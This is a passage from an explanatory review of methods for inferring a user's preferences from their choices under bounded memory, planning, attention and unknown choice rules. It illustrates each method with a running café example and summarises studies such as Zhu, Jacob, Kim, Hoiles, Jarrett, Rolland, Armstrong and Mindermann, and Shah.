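3. Calculate the probability that a user with that belief would take the action the observer saw.
4. Multiply the weight of each guessed memory by this probability, and the weight of each forgetting rate by the weighted average over its memories.
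5. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one.

Suppose the worker prefers the far café by 1 and sees a sign on Monday saying it's open all week. The worker either never forgets the sign or forgets it with probability 0.5 each night, and the observer considers these two rates equally likely. After forgetting, the worker assumes the far café is closed and always goes to the near one.

On Tuesday, the worker goes to the far café. This has probability 0.731 if they never forget. With the higher forgetting rate, half of the guessed memories have lost the sign and assign the far café zero probability, so the average is 0.366. The odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of perfect memory, and only the guesses that still include the sign keep any weight.

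On Wednesday, the worker goes to the near café. A worker who never forgets does this with probability 0.269. With the higher forgetting rate, the worker has forgotten the sign in half of the surviving guesses, so the average probability of going there is 0.634. The probability that the worker is forgetful rises from 33% to 54%, and the probability that they have already forgotten the sign is 43%. Another lunch at the near café on Thursday raises the probability that the worker is forgetful to 80%. An assistant could use these figures to decide when to mention the sign again.

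Zhu and colleagues tested the model in a T-maze, a simple maze that researchers use to study working memory. A simulated user starts in a corridor and can look into a room at the bottom to see an object, such as a ball. To earn a reward, they must then go to the arm at the top that contains the same object, and the reward is larger if they get there sooner. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with probability θ. Training the user separately for different values of θ produced these patterns:

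| Chance of forgetting per step | What the simulated user did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Looked once and went straight to the correct arm |
| 0.4 | Stayed to look at the object several times before leaving |
| 0.7 | Set off, forgot the object and went back to check |
| 1 | Skipped the room and guessed |

All four users had the same objective, but an observer who assumed they had perfect memories might think that the second liked the room and that the fourth didn't care about the reward.

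To test the inference, Zhu and colleagues drew the true forgetting rate from the eleven values 0, 0.1, …, 1 and observed each user for 100 steps. The final estimate was off by 0.0087 on average, compared with about 0.27 for always guessing 0.5. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, a rate of 0.6 was at first about as plausible under the filter, since the two rates often lead to the same actions.

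They also trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the user of what they had seen, or suggest the next move. Suggestions carried a larger penalty than reminders. The assistant rarely interrupted users with a forgetting rate of 0.3 or less. It gave more reminders and suggestions to moderately forgetful users, and mostly suggested moves to those who would have forgotten a reminder immediately. The simulated users always believed reminders, but real people may not.

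All of this validation was in simulation. The method was given the maze's rules and the form of the forgetting, and the true forgetting rate was always one of the candidate values. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic users. In the maze, memories only disappear, whereas a person may clearly remember a key as a ball. It's also unclear how well the method handles noisier choices, because higher values of the noise parameter mean more reliable choices in the main text but more random ones in the appendix, which reports the tests.

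The method also took the user's objective as given. In the café example, the worker's preference for the far café was fixed, and only their forgetfulness was inferred. The forgetful worker who prefers the far café would produce the three lunches with probability 0.214. Someone who prefers the near café by 1 and remembers the sign perfectly would produce them with probability 0.144, so the evidence favours the forgetful worker by only about 1.5 to 1.

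## Modelling how far the user plans and what the user notices

A user can know everything relevant, remember all of it, and still miss the best option because finding it takes too much planning. Suppose roadworks close the direct street to the far café on eight of the ten lunchtimes. A detour through the side streets takes no longer but has several more turns. The worker goes to the far café on the two days the street is open, and to the near café on the other eight.

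The Boltzmann rule doesn't account for how hard an option is to find, so the closed street makes no difference. The far café is worth as much by the detour as by the direct street, so under this rule it has the same probability on all ten days, and the pattern is a coincidence.

### Planning on a budget

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give the user a budget, the length of time the user can run a search before having to act. They call the budget beta, but it is b here to distinguish it from the beta of the Boltzmann rule. The search has to be an anytime algorithm, meaning one that improves its answer step by step and has an answer ready whenever it stops. For example, the worker's search might extend every possible route by one more turn at each step. If it stops after two turns, it has found the direct street but not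 the detour.

The observer can't see the budget, which may also change from one decision to the next. The model therefore has a separate probability distribution over budgets for each user, and the likelihood of an action is a sum over all the budgets the user might have had:

P(action) = Σ P(b | user) × P(action | objective, b)

The observer then looks for the objective and the budget distributions that make the recorded actions most probable. The sum takes little compute, because a 20-step search also produces the answers it would have given if stopped after 1, 2 or 19 steps.

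For the ten lunches, suppose the worker prefers one café by 1 and beta is 1. Suppose also that on 80% of days the worker's budget is too small to find the detour, so they go to the near café.

| Explanation | P(near), street closed | P(near), street open | Probability of the ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes near, always finds the detour | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.0059 |
| Likes far, always finds the detour | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.000015 |
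| Likes near, usually misses the detour | 0.946 | 0.731 | 0.046 |
| Likes far, usually misses the detour | 0.854 | 0.269 | 0.151 |

An observer who assumes the worker always finds the detour again gets odds of 403 to 1 in favour of "likes near". If the worker usually misses it, the same lunches favour "likes far" by about 3.2 to 1. The figure of 0.854 also came up for a worker who wrongly thought the far café was closed on 80% of days, but that worker would miss the café just as often with the street open. Here the misses depend on how hard the search is, so the observer can check them against the map.

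The remedy is different too. A worker who misses the detour needs directions, and news about opening hours would be no use to them.

### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues first tried the method on simulated users in a maze with five exits, each worth a different amount. The users looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead and used a rule of thumb to judge where those moves led. The budget model correctly predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that assumed everyone had a budget of 20. It also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, whereas the Boltzmann model showed no significant difference between the users.

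This was a favourable test, because the users followed exactly the algorithm that the budget model assumes, including its rule of thumb. The competition was also weak, since a random guess among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. Although the model inferred the budgets correctly, more than half its predictions were wrong. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the estimated values of the exits, which represent what the users wanted in the model.

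The human data come from 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. A literal speaker calls a purple patch "purple", but a speaker who thinks about the listener may call it "blue" if another patch is a better example of purple. The budget is the number of steps of such reasoning, and the task is to infer from the description which colour the speaker meant.

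They also predicted moves in human chess games. The model of the player was Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method that explores possible continuations one at a time, and the budget was the number of positions it explored. In chess the rival wasn't a Boltzmann model but an earlier one that varied how far the search strays from a player's habitual moves. Both models were fitted separately to groups of players or games:

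| Task and grouping | Budget model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Colours, by players' skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colours, by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, by player's rating | 44.17% | 43.77% |
| Chess, by opponent's rating | 44.17% | 43.84% |
| Chess, by time allowed | 44.15% | 43.61% |

These differences are tiny, and the budget model did worse than its rival for colours grouped by difficulty. It even did worse than a model in which every speaker is literal, which scored 83.3%.

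The inferred budgets are better evidence. They were larger for stronger chess players, for games against stronger opponents and for slower games, even though each group's budget distribution was fitted separately and nothing forced that order. In the colour game, the weakest players were inferred to be purely literal speakers and the stronger ones a mixture. So the budgets seem to measure something about how people think. But the chess players were known to want to win, and the speakers to want to communicate one of three colours. Neither task shows that the method can recover a lasting preference that the observer doesn't already know.

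### Foresight that changes from moment to moment

The budgets in these tests varied between groups of people or games. A person's foresight may also change within seconds, for instance when a car approaches. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, infer a planning depth that depends on the situation. They make three assumptions:

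- The user has one objective, whatever the depth of planning.
- At depth h, the user adds up the rewards of the next h steps and relies on a learned estimate for everything after that.
- The probability of each depth depends on the current state.

The resulting choice rule is a mixture, with weights that change as the situation changes:

P(action | state) = Σ P(h | state) × P<sub>h</sub>(action | state)

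The method first learns a reward function that separates people's actions from those of simulated planners, one for each depth, while the planners learn to earn that reward. It then freezes the reward and the planners, and fits the weights P(h | state) to what people did.

Kim and colleagues used two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 people crossed a road on foot within 30 seconds, and the candidate planning depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway, and the candidate depths ranged from 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The table gives the share of actions that each model predicted correctly on maps and traffic scenarios not used for fitting.

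| Model | Crossing on foot | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no limit on planning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths, varying with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying actions, no objective | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Simple time-to-collision rule | 48.5% | 79.4% |

The headline gains over the standard method are about ten and nine percentage points, but a single fixed planning depth already achieved most of the gain on foot. The fairest baseline for foresight that changes from moment to moment is the mixture that stays fixed within an episode. Against that baseline, the gain is 3.0 points on foot and 4.3 on the highway. Copying people's actions without inferring any objective gave even better predictions, and on the highway so did a simple rule based on the time left before a collision.

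Allowing planning depth to vary improved predictions but didn't change the inferred reward much. The rewards inferred with and without variable depth had a correlation of about 0.75 on foot and 0.86 on the highway, close to the agreement between two runs of the same method. Kim and colleagues don't claim that the inferred reward is the true one. The simulated planners also received part of the task's real score, such as the collision penalty, so their behaviour didn't depend on the inferred reward alone.

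Separating reward from planning did help to explain why people often waited. The inferred reward favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten combinations of road position and distance to the nearest car, but in six of them people waited more often than they stepped forward. An observer who took each action as a direct sign of what people liked would conclude that they preferred waiting in those six.

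The inferred depth may not match how far ahead a person really looks, because depth in this model partly measures how much a planner depends on an imperfect estimate of later rewards. If each planner's estimate were perfect, planners of every depth would on average receive the same training signal.

Kim and colleagues compared inferred planning depth with questionnaire answers. People whose inferred depth varied less reported more anxiety (a correlation of −0.30), but this relation was no longer statistically significant after controlling for task score. On the highway, more impulsive people changed their depth more when a vehicle was near, but the corresponding result on foot was not statistically significant. The highway measure also agreed poorly between training runs. As Kim and colleagues suggest, a better test would be to put people under time pressure and see whether the inferred depth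 falls.

### Paying for information

Sometimes the user could easily find out which option is best, but finding out isn't worth the trouble. Economists call this rational inattention, a theory that Christopher Sims developed. The user chooses how closely to look as well as what to do, and looking closely costs more. Let x be the true state of the world and y the signal the user gets from looking. The user picks the way of looking that maximises

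Σ<sub>y</sub> P(y) × [best expected utility after seeing y] − cost of looking

Suppose the far café is open on half of all days, at random. Lunch is worth 5 at the near café, 6 at the far one if it's open, and 2 if the worker walks there and finds it shut. The worker can glance from the corner to see whether the far café's lights are on, which gives the right answer 80% of the time and subtracts 0.05 for the bother. A phone call always gives the right answer and subtracts 0.6. On special days the far café serves the worker's favourite dish, and lunch there is worth 10.

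| Way of looking | Net value, ordinary day | Net value, special day |
|---|---|---|
| Don't look | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| Glance | 5.05 | 6.65 |
| Phone | 4.90 | 6.90 |

On ordinary days the worker glances and is wrong one time in five. On special days they phone and make no mistakes. The worker's error rate therefore depends on the stakes, and an observer who estimated it on ordinary days would expect too many mistakes on special ones.

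The observer doesn't know what the user saw or how much effort looking takes. Caplin, Dean and Martin devised a revealed-preference test for this case, which Krishnamurthy sets out as a list of inequalities. The observer needs to know the true state on each day, how common each state is, and how often the user takes each action in each state. The record must cover at least two settings where the rewards differ but looking is equally hard, because with only one, the condition on attention rules nothing out.

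Some utility function and some cost of looking can explain the record if and only if the record meets two conditions. One, called "no improving action switches", is that each action was the best available given how the world usually was when the user took it. When the worker goes to the far café on an ordinary day, it is open 80% of the time, so the trip is worth 5.2 on average, more than the near café's 5. When they go to the near café, the far one would have been worth only 2.8.

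The other condition, "no improving attention cycles", is that the user couldn't have done better overall by swapping their ways of looking between settings. Before costs, glancing on an ordinary day and phoning on a special one are worth 5.1 + 7.5 = 12.6. Swapping them gives 5.5 + 6.7 = 12.2. The costs cancel because both arrangements involve one glance and one call. A worker who phoned on ordinary days and glanced on special ones would therefore fail the test whatever the costs were.

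The inequalities also limit how much utility the worker loses by phoning instead of glancing. The worker didn't phone on ordinary days, so the difference must be at least 0.4, and they did phone on special days, so it can't be more than 0.8. The true difference is 0.55. These calculations assume the observer knows how much the worker values each lunch. An observer who has to infer those values too will find many utility functions that explain the record equally well. One of them always gives every outcome the same score, so passing the test means little unless the observer excludes that function or measures by how much the record passes.

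Many economists assume that the cost of looking is proportional to the mutual information between the state and the signal, which measures how much looking reduces the user's uncertainty. This assumption makes the test stricter. In natural-log units, the glance provides 0.19 and the phone call 0.69. The glance is worthwhile on an ordinary day only if the cost per unit of information is at most about 0.52, but that cost must be at least 0.8 for the call not to be worthwhile. No value satisfies both conditions, so the same worker, with the same choices and tastes, passes the general test but fails this one.

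Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, applied both kinds of test to 140,000 videos. For the stricter test, they used a family of costs based on Rényi mutual information, which includes the usual measure as a special case. The state was a video's popularity, measured by its view count, and the action was how much viewers commented and whether they liked or disliked the video. They grouped the videos either by category or by using a neural network to cluster titles and thumbnails, since people respond to how a video looks before they know what is in it.

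Hoiles and colleagues treat each group of about 3,500 viewers as a single user. Most groups behaved as if they were maximising a utility function under costly attention, a result the researchers describe as surprising. They also conclude that people prefer to comment on videos that seem popular.

It is hard to say what this shows about any one person. A group of viewers with different tastes may pass the test even though none of them has the inferred utility function. A popular video will also collect more comments than an obscure one even if every viewer is equally likely to comment. And more comments may bring more views, in which case popularity is partly a result of the commenting it is supposed to explain.

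### Models that can only be simulated

All the methods so far require calculating the probability of the user's actions under the model. This may be impossible for a detailed model of eyes, memory and learning, especially if the record contains only totals or averages. Approximate Bayesian computation uses simulation instead. The modeller draws parameter values from the prior, simulates a user with those values, and measures how far the simulated record is from the real one. The values whose simulated records are close to the real one form an approximate posterior.

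How well simulations can distinguish between explanations depends on how the modeller measures their closeness to the record. Two explanations from the roadworks table are that the worker likes the far café but usually misses the detour, and that the worker likes the near one and always finds the detour. Suppose the modeller simulates each 10,000 times and keeps every run with eight near lunches in total. About 3,200 runs remain under the first explanation and 2,700 under the second, which is hardly any evidence. If the modeller also requires the two far lunches to fall on days when the street was open, about 1,500 runs remain under the first and 59 under the second. The total alone omits which days the worker went to each café, and so loses nearly all the record's information about the detour.

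*Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* applies the method to people looking for an item in a computer menu. The simulated user learns by trial and error where to look in a menu of eight items, with a reward for the right answer and a penalty for time. The aim was to infer how long people's eyes rest on each item from click times alone.

Each simulation took hours because the simulated user had to practise on 20 million searches for every new setting. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical curve to predict the mismatch at untried settings, and ran the next simulation where the mismatch might be small.

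Earlier modellers had taken a value of 400 milliseconds per look from the literature, which gave an average search time of 1.49 seconds. People actually took 0.92. The new method inferred 244 milliseconds and predicted 0.93 seconds. The close match was misleading, however. People gave up quickly when the item wasn't in the menu, while the simulated user went on searching for several times as long. The researchers then fitted searches with and without the item separately and added features to the model one at a time:

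| Model | Inferred length of a look | Search time, item absent | Search time, item present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 210 ms | 1,500 ms | 770 ms |
| Adds a delay for clicking | 170 ms | 1,300 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Also lets users recall the whole menu | 290 ms | 570 ms | 980 ms |
| Also adds peripheral vision | 280 ms | 640 ms | 1,000 ms |
| What people did | – | 490 ms | 970 ms |

The ability to recall menus improved the fit most. But the inferred length of a look ranged from 170 to 290 milliseconds depending on the model, so its accuracy depends on the rest of the model. Eye tracking provides a partial check. When the item was absent, people's looks lasted 230 milliseconds on average, which is closer to the original model's 210 than to the 280 or 290 of the models that fit the click times much better. When the item was present, looks lasted 420 milliseconds, and the later models matched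 this well once the delay for clicking was included.

The researchers also fitted the last model to five individuals. The estimated chance of recalling a menu ranged from 54% to 76%, and the individual models mostly predicted better than one fitted to everybody. Their accuracy was fairly similar for everyone except the person furthest from the average.

Where people looked was harder to explain. When the researchers trained the same simulated user again, it sometimes learned a different search pattern, probably because several patterns are almost equally good. Two people who follow different patterns may therefore have the same limits and wants.

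### Choosing a model

A modeller who puts the user's limits in the wrong part of the model may mistake their effects for the user's goals. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) demonstrate this in *Inverse Decision Modeling* with two biased simulated doctors. Half the patients have a disease, and each test is right 70% of the time. A correct diagnosis adds 10 points to the doctor's score, a wrong one subtracts 36, and each test subtracts 1. The probability of disease is 84% after two positive tests and 93% after three. An unbiased doctor waits for the third. Both biased doctors stop after two, one because it overrates the tests and the other because it reads them correctly but is willing to decide on less evidence.

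When Jarrett and colleagues assumed perfect rationality and inferred only a reward function, they estimated that the loss from a wrong diagnosis was 2.7 times the gain from a right one for the first doctor and 2.6 times for the second. The true ratio is 3.6, so both doctors appeared to care less about misdiagnosis than they really did, and they looked almost the same.

In inverse decision modelling, the modeller fixes some of the model's parameters as a standard and infers the rest. The method could tell the two biases apart when the reward was fixed at its true value. It inferred how consistently each doctor chose the best action, how optimistic their view of the tests was, and how readily they changed their beliefs.

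Jarrett and colleagues also applied it to records of 1,737 patients in a dementia study, with a reward they had specified themselves. Clinicians appeared less optimistic about patients over 75, women and carriers of a genetic risk factor. This agrees with medical knowledge, but there was no separate measure of the clinicians' beliefs. Jarrett and colleagues say only that the clinicians behaved "as if" they had these biases.

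The methods differ in what the modeller has to know before starting:

| Method | Suits a user who | The modeller must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Latent budgets | Misses options that take long to find | The search algorithm and how the user judges an unfinished search |
| Variable depth | Acts in real time with changing foresight | A simulator of the task and a list of candidate depths |
| Rational inattention | Could find out but may not bother | The true states, their frequencies, and at least two settings with different rewards |
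| Approximate Bayesian computation | Fits a detailed model with no usable formula | A simulator, a prior and a measure of closeness |
| Inverse decision modelling | Pursues a known goal imperfectly | The objective, or whichever other parameters serve as the standard |

Approximate Bayesian computation is a way of fitting a model rather than a theory of the user, so a modeller can combine it with any of the other approaches. The menu study, for example, combined it with a model of a user who makes the best use of limited vision and memory. None of the human studies here checked an inferred objective against an independent record of what people wanted, so a modeller has little reason to prefer one method on its track record. The choice of method will often depend on the available data. Someone with a log of lunches but no record of when the far café was open can't run the test for rational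 inattention.

A small experiment can help to choose between several possible methods. If the observer gives the worker printed directions for the detour, a worker who liked the far café but couldn't find the way should start going there when the street is closed, while one who prefers the near café should carry on as before. The observer can distinguish two reasons for missing the detour by offering a discount at the far café without directions. A worker with a fixed planning budget will use the discount mainly when the street is open, but one who hadn't thought the detour worth working out now has a reason to do so, and should also come when the street is closed.

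## What choices alone cannot settle

Suppose the observer knows exactly what the worker would do in every possible situation and has unlimited time to calculate. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano (2015) calls inferring what a person wants under these conditions the "easy" version of the problem, and considers even this version wide open. How much the worker's behaviour leaves unsettled depends mainly on whether the observer also knows the choice rule.

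### What a known choice rule leaves open

Under the Boltzmann rule, choices determine only beta times the difference in value between options, so they cannot determine the scale of the objective. Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the choices unchanged. Neither the scale nor the constant affects which outcomes the user prefers.

Reward shaping can change the objective much more. Pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and replace the reward with

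r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a high potential adds to the reward now, but the next step subtracts the same amount after discounting. These changes cancel along any path, except for the potential of the starting state, which the user can't change.

Take an example with two states, "ate at the near café last time" and "ate at the far café last time". A near lunch is worth 1 and a far lunch 0, beta is 1, and the discount factor is 0.9 per lunch. Now give the state "ate at the far café" a potential of 10 and the other state a potential of 0. The soft Bellman equation gives these values:

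| Last lunch | Next lunch | Original reward | Value including later lunches | Reshaped reward | Value including later lunches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Near | 1 | 12.82 | 1 | 12.82 |
| Near | Far | 0 | 11.82 | 9 | 11.82 |
| Far | Near | 1 | 12.82 | −9 | 2.82 |
| Far | Far | 0 | 11.82 | −1 | 1.82 |

Whichever café the worker used last, the near one scores exactly 1 higher under both objectives, so the worker goes there 73% of the time. The reshaped reward looks like a strong liking for the far café, but a lower reward at the following lunch offsets it.

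The two objectives predict different choices on the worker's last day in the job, when only the immediate reward counts because no later lunch follows. The original objective still gives the near café a probability of 73%, while the reshaped one gives the far café a probability above 99.9%.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate an earlier theorem that measures this freedom. Take any policy π that gives every action some chance, and assign each state any value V(s) you like. Exactly one reward function then produces that policy and those values:

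r(s, a) = (1/beta) × ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

The observer can therefore choose one number freely for each state, even knowing the choice rule, the discount factor and the whole policy.

### What varied environments add

Watching the user in a second environment, or with a different discount factor, can remove most of this freedom. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for whether two settings are enough to recover the reward up to a constant. For each action, let P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub> be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two settings, and let γ<sub>1</sub> and γ<sub>2</sub> be the discount factors. They place I − γ<sub>1</sub>P<sub>1</sub> beside I − γ<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>, where I is the identity matrix, and stack the results for all the actions. The reward is recoverable if and only if the stacked matrix's rank (the number of independent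 equations) is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states.

The café example passes the test. On a last day the discount factor is effectively 0, and the worker's choices then show that a near lunch is worth 1 more than a far one in both states. Reshaping changes that difference by 0.9 times the difference between the potentials, so only equal potentials fit both kinds of day, and equal potentials just add a constant. This assumes the worker wants the same things on a last day as on any other, which would be false if they went to the near café to say goodbye to the staff. The test can also mislead in practice, because observers usually have to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can make the rank look higher than it is.

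Some parts of a user's objective stay hidden however many environments the observer sees. Suppose each sunny day is worth an extra 5 points to the worker. Nothing they do affects the weather, so the 5 points never influence a choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward cannot be identified whenever the state includes a variable, like the weather here, that changes independently of the user's actions. The missing information matters only once the worker can choose between climates, for example when they are offered a job in a sunnier city.

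Econometricians often narrow the set of possible objectives, for example by describing the objective with a few parameters or by setting the reward for one option to zero in every state. If we set the reward for far lunches to zero in the example, only the original objective remains. But this would be the result even if the worker's true objective were the reshaped one. The restriction is reasonable when there is an independent reason for it, such as an option of staying at the desk that really is worth the same every day.

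### Any objective fits under some choice rule

Everything so far takes the choice rule as given. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens when the observer must also infer the rule. They let the rule be any function that turns an objective into a policy, and call a rule and an objective compatible with the observed policy if applying the rule to the objective produces that policy.

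Their basic theorem is that every objective is compatible with every policy under some rule for turning objectives into policies. The proof uses the rule that returns the observed policy whatever the objective.

Suppose the worker eats at the near café from Monday to Thursday and at the far one on Friday. Each of these explanations fits perfectly:

| Choice rule | Objective |
|---|---|
| Follow the timetable, whatever the objective | Zero for every lunch |
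| Greedy: take the highest immediate reward | 1 for following the timetable, 0 for departing from it |
| Reversed greedy: take the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following the timetable, 0 for departing from it |
| Take the best lunch that time allows | Prefers the far café, but has a long break only on Fridays |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the top three pairs degenerate. A colleague would probably give something like the last explanation, but nothing in the worker's behaviour favours it. More environments helped with reward shaping, but they won't help here because a rule that ignores the objective can return the right behaviour in every environment.

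To calculate the probability of the choices given an objective, a Bayesian observer must average over the possible rules, which requires a prior probability for each rule. Suppose the worker may follow either the Boltzmann rule or its reverse, which makes worse options more probable. Someone who prefers the near café by 1 and follows the ordinary rule goes there 73% of the time, and so does someone who prefers the far café by 1 and follows the reverse. If both objectives are equally likely at the start and the reverse rule has a prior probability of 1%, the probability that the worker prefers the near café can never exceed 99%, however many lunches the observer sees. It stays at 50% if the reverse rule has a prior of 50%.

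The same problem was milder for the worker who wrongly thought the far café was closed, because the worker's response to a message about its opening hours could reveal the false belief. Here the policy already includes the worker's response to any message, so sending one would add no new evidence.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations would favor the degenerate ones, even though they look contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

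Applying a compatible rule to its objective produces the policy, so no compatible pair can have a much shorter description than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a short instruction, such as "ignore the objective" or "score 1 for whatever the policy does", so it is close to the shortest possible explanation. Similarly, any explanation can be turned into one with the opposite objective. Negating the objective and having the rule negate it again leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few characters to the description.

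Simplicity misleads the observer only if the sensible explanation is also noticeably longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. A full account of someone's errors would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. So a sensible explanation contains many judgements that nobody could infer from the policy.

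The theorem that any objective fits the choices doesn't depend on simplicity, but the simplicity results depend on the programming language. The length of the shortest program for an explanation differs between any two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. One could even design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann get their results by calling a language reasonable if it can express operations like "ignore the objective" briefly. Most ordinary languages can, but what makes a language reasonable in general is an open question.

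The size of the difference in length matters too. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the sensible explanation is 100 bits longer than a degenerate one, it starts out about 10<sup>30</sup> times less probable, and the choices can't correct this because both explanations predict them equally well. The same arithmetic weakens the result about opposites. That result shows only that the two explanations are close in length, not which is shorter. If the two reversals add ten bits, the opposite explanation is about 1,000 times less probable, which seems a decent reason to reject it. So the degenerate pairs are the greater threat, provided the conjecture is true.

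Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the rule and the objective to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but it allows mixtures that use one pair in some situations and another pair in others.

### What the wrong objective could cost

An assistant that knows nothing about the user's objective cannot guarantee that its regret (its shortfall from the best policy) will be low. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for some objective.

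The result is easy to check with two cafés. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the assistant books the near café with probability q. The expected regret is 2(1 − q) if the worker scores the near café 1 and the far one −1, and 2q if the scores are reversed. These sum to 2, so at least one is 1 or more, and the assistant can't guarantee an expected regret below half the largest possible regret, which is 2. Booking either café with equal probability gives an expected regret of 1 in both cases.

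This is a worst-case statement. If an assistant has good reason to be 90% sure that the worker scores the near café 1 and the far one −1, it can book the near one every day with an expected regret of only 0.2, but the choices alone can't provide that reason.

### Reading regret as a sign of error

People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, which the two call normative assumptions. One candidate is that when people express regret about a choice, it was probably a mistake.

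Suppose the worker says "I should have gone to the far one" after five of the eight near lunches. If people say this after 60% of their mistakes and 10% of the choices that suited them, the remarks favour "likes far" by about 680 to 1. If the two percentages are swapped, the same remarks favour "likes near" by about 680 to 1. The remarks are behaviour too, so the complete policy already includes them and the degenerate explanations reproduce them. They are evidence about the objective only under an assumption about when people express regret.

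That assumption is plausible but crude, because people also express regret out of politeness. The post *Normative assumptions* suggests asking people further questions about regret and assuming that their answers are correct, or looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. Either approach would narrow the range of explanations but add another assumption.

Looking inside the decision maker can also help show what they want. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and she decides to stay in. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that she will. These objectives are opposites in this hand, but either would explain her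 choice. Someone who could see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner would know which objective she had, but with a real brain they would first have to establish which activity represents the cards.

Computational rationality makes its own normative assumption, that users do the best they can with limited cognitive capacity. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that, in theory, this could explain many biases as the best use of limited computation in our ancestors' environments. They object that such reinterpretation seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes our goals are roughly those of evolution, which they think is clearly false.

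### Learning the choice rule from data

A modeller could also try to learn how people choose, with as few assumptions as possible. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) represents the choice rule by a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Its methods assume that the user plans the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. In a podcast interview with Filan, Shah says it isn't clear what "the same way" means, since a rule with a separate exception for every task is technically one rule. In practice, the methods rely on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions.

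That assumption still allows a user who minimises the opposite of their reward, so Shah and colleagues tried adding two further assumptions, one at a time. In one version, the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks, learns the choice rule from those, and holds it fixed while inferring the rewards in the rest. In the other, the observer assumes the user is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate perfect planners in simulated tasks, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the user's behaviour.

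They tested both on simulated users in random 14-by-14 mazes with rewards on seven squares. The six kinds of user were perfect planners, short-sighted planners, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and users who were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed. Each kind was simulated with and without Boltzmann noise. The score is the true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum possible true reward.

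| Method | Users without noise | Users with noise | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the rule from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Learn the rule, starting from near-optimal | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Assume the Boltzmann rule | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Assume perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Replace the network with a fixed exact planner | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |
| Learn the rule and the rewards together from scratch | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |

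On average, learning the rule worked better than assuming a standard one, but Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit is small compared with the loss from using a neural network that plans only approximately. For the perfect planner, the exact method earned 98.1% of the reward, against 86.9% when the network learned from known rewards. The comparison holds for users without noise. With noisy users, the exact method did so badly that its overall average was well below that of both learning methods. It would be fairer to say that an exact planner is better when its assumptions are nearly right and much worse when they aren't. All the users were simulated, and most were close to optimal.

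The bottom row shows the results for the method that makes neither extra assumption. In new mazes with the same rewards, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 62% for the method that had learned from known rewards. But pursuing its inferred rewards earned almost nothing, which Shah tells Filan is what one would expect from a reward chosen at random.

Tasks with known rewards therefore seem to be the most promising source of help, but the experimenter has to know what participants want. Filan suggests paying them in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected value, whereas £100 may be worth less than twice £50. The experimenter therefore knows the value of the payoffs more reliably than with money, but only if participants reason correctly about chances. People also may not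 choose lunch the way they choose between bundles of tickets. Shah and colleagues themselves expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task.

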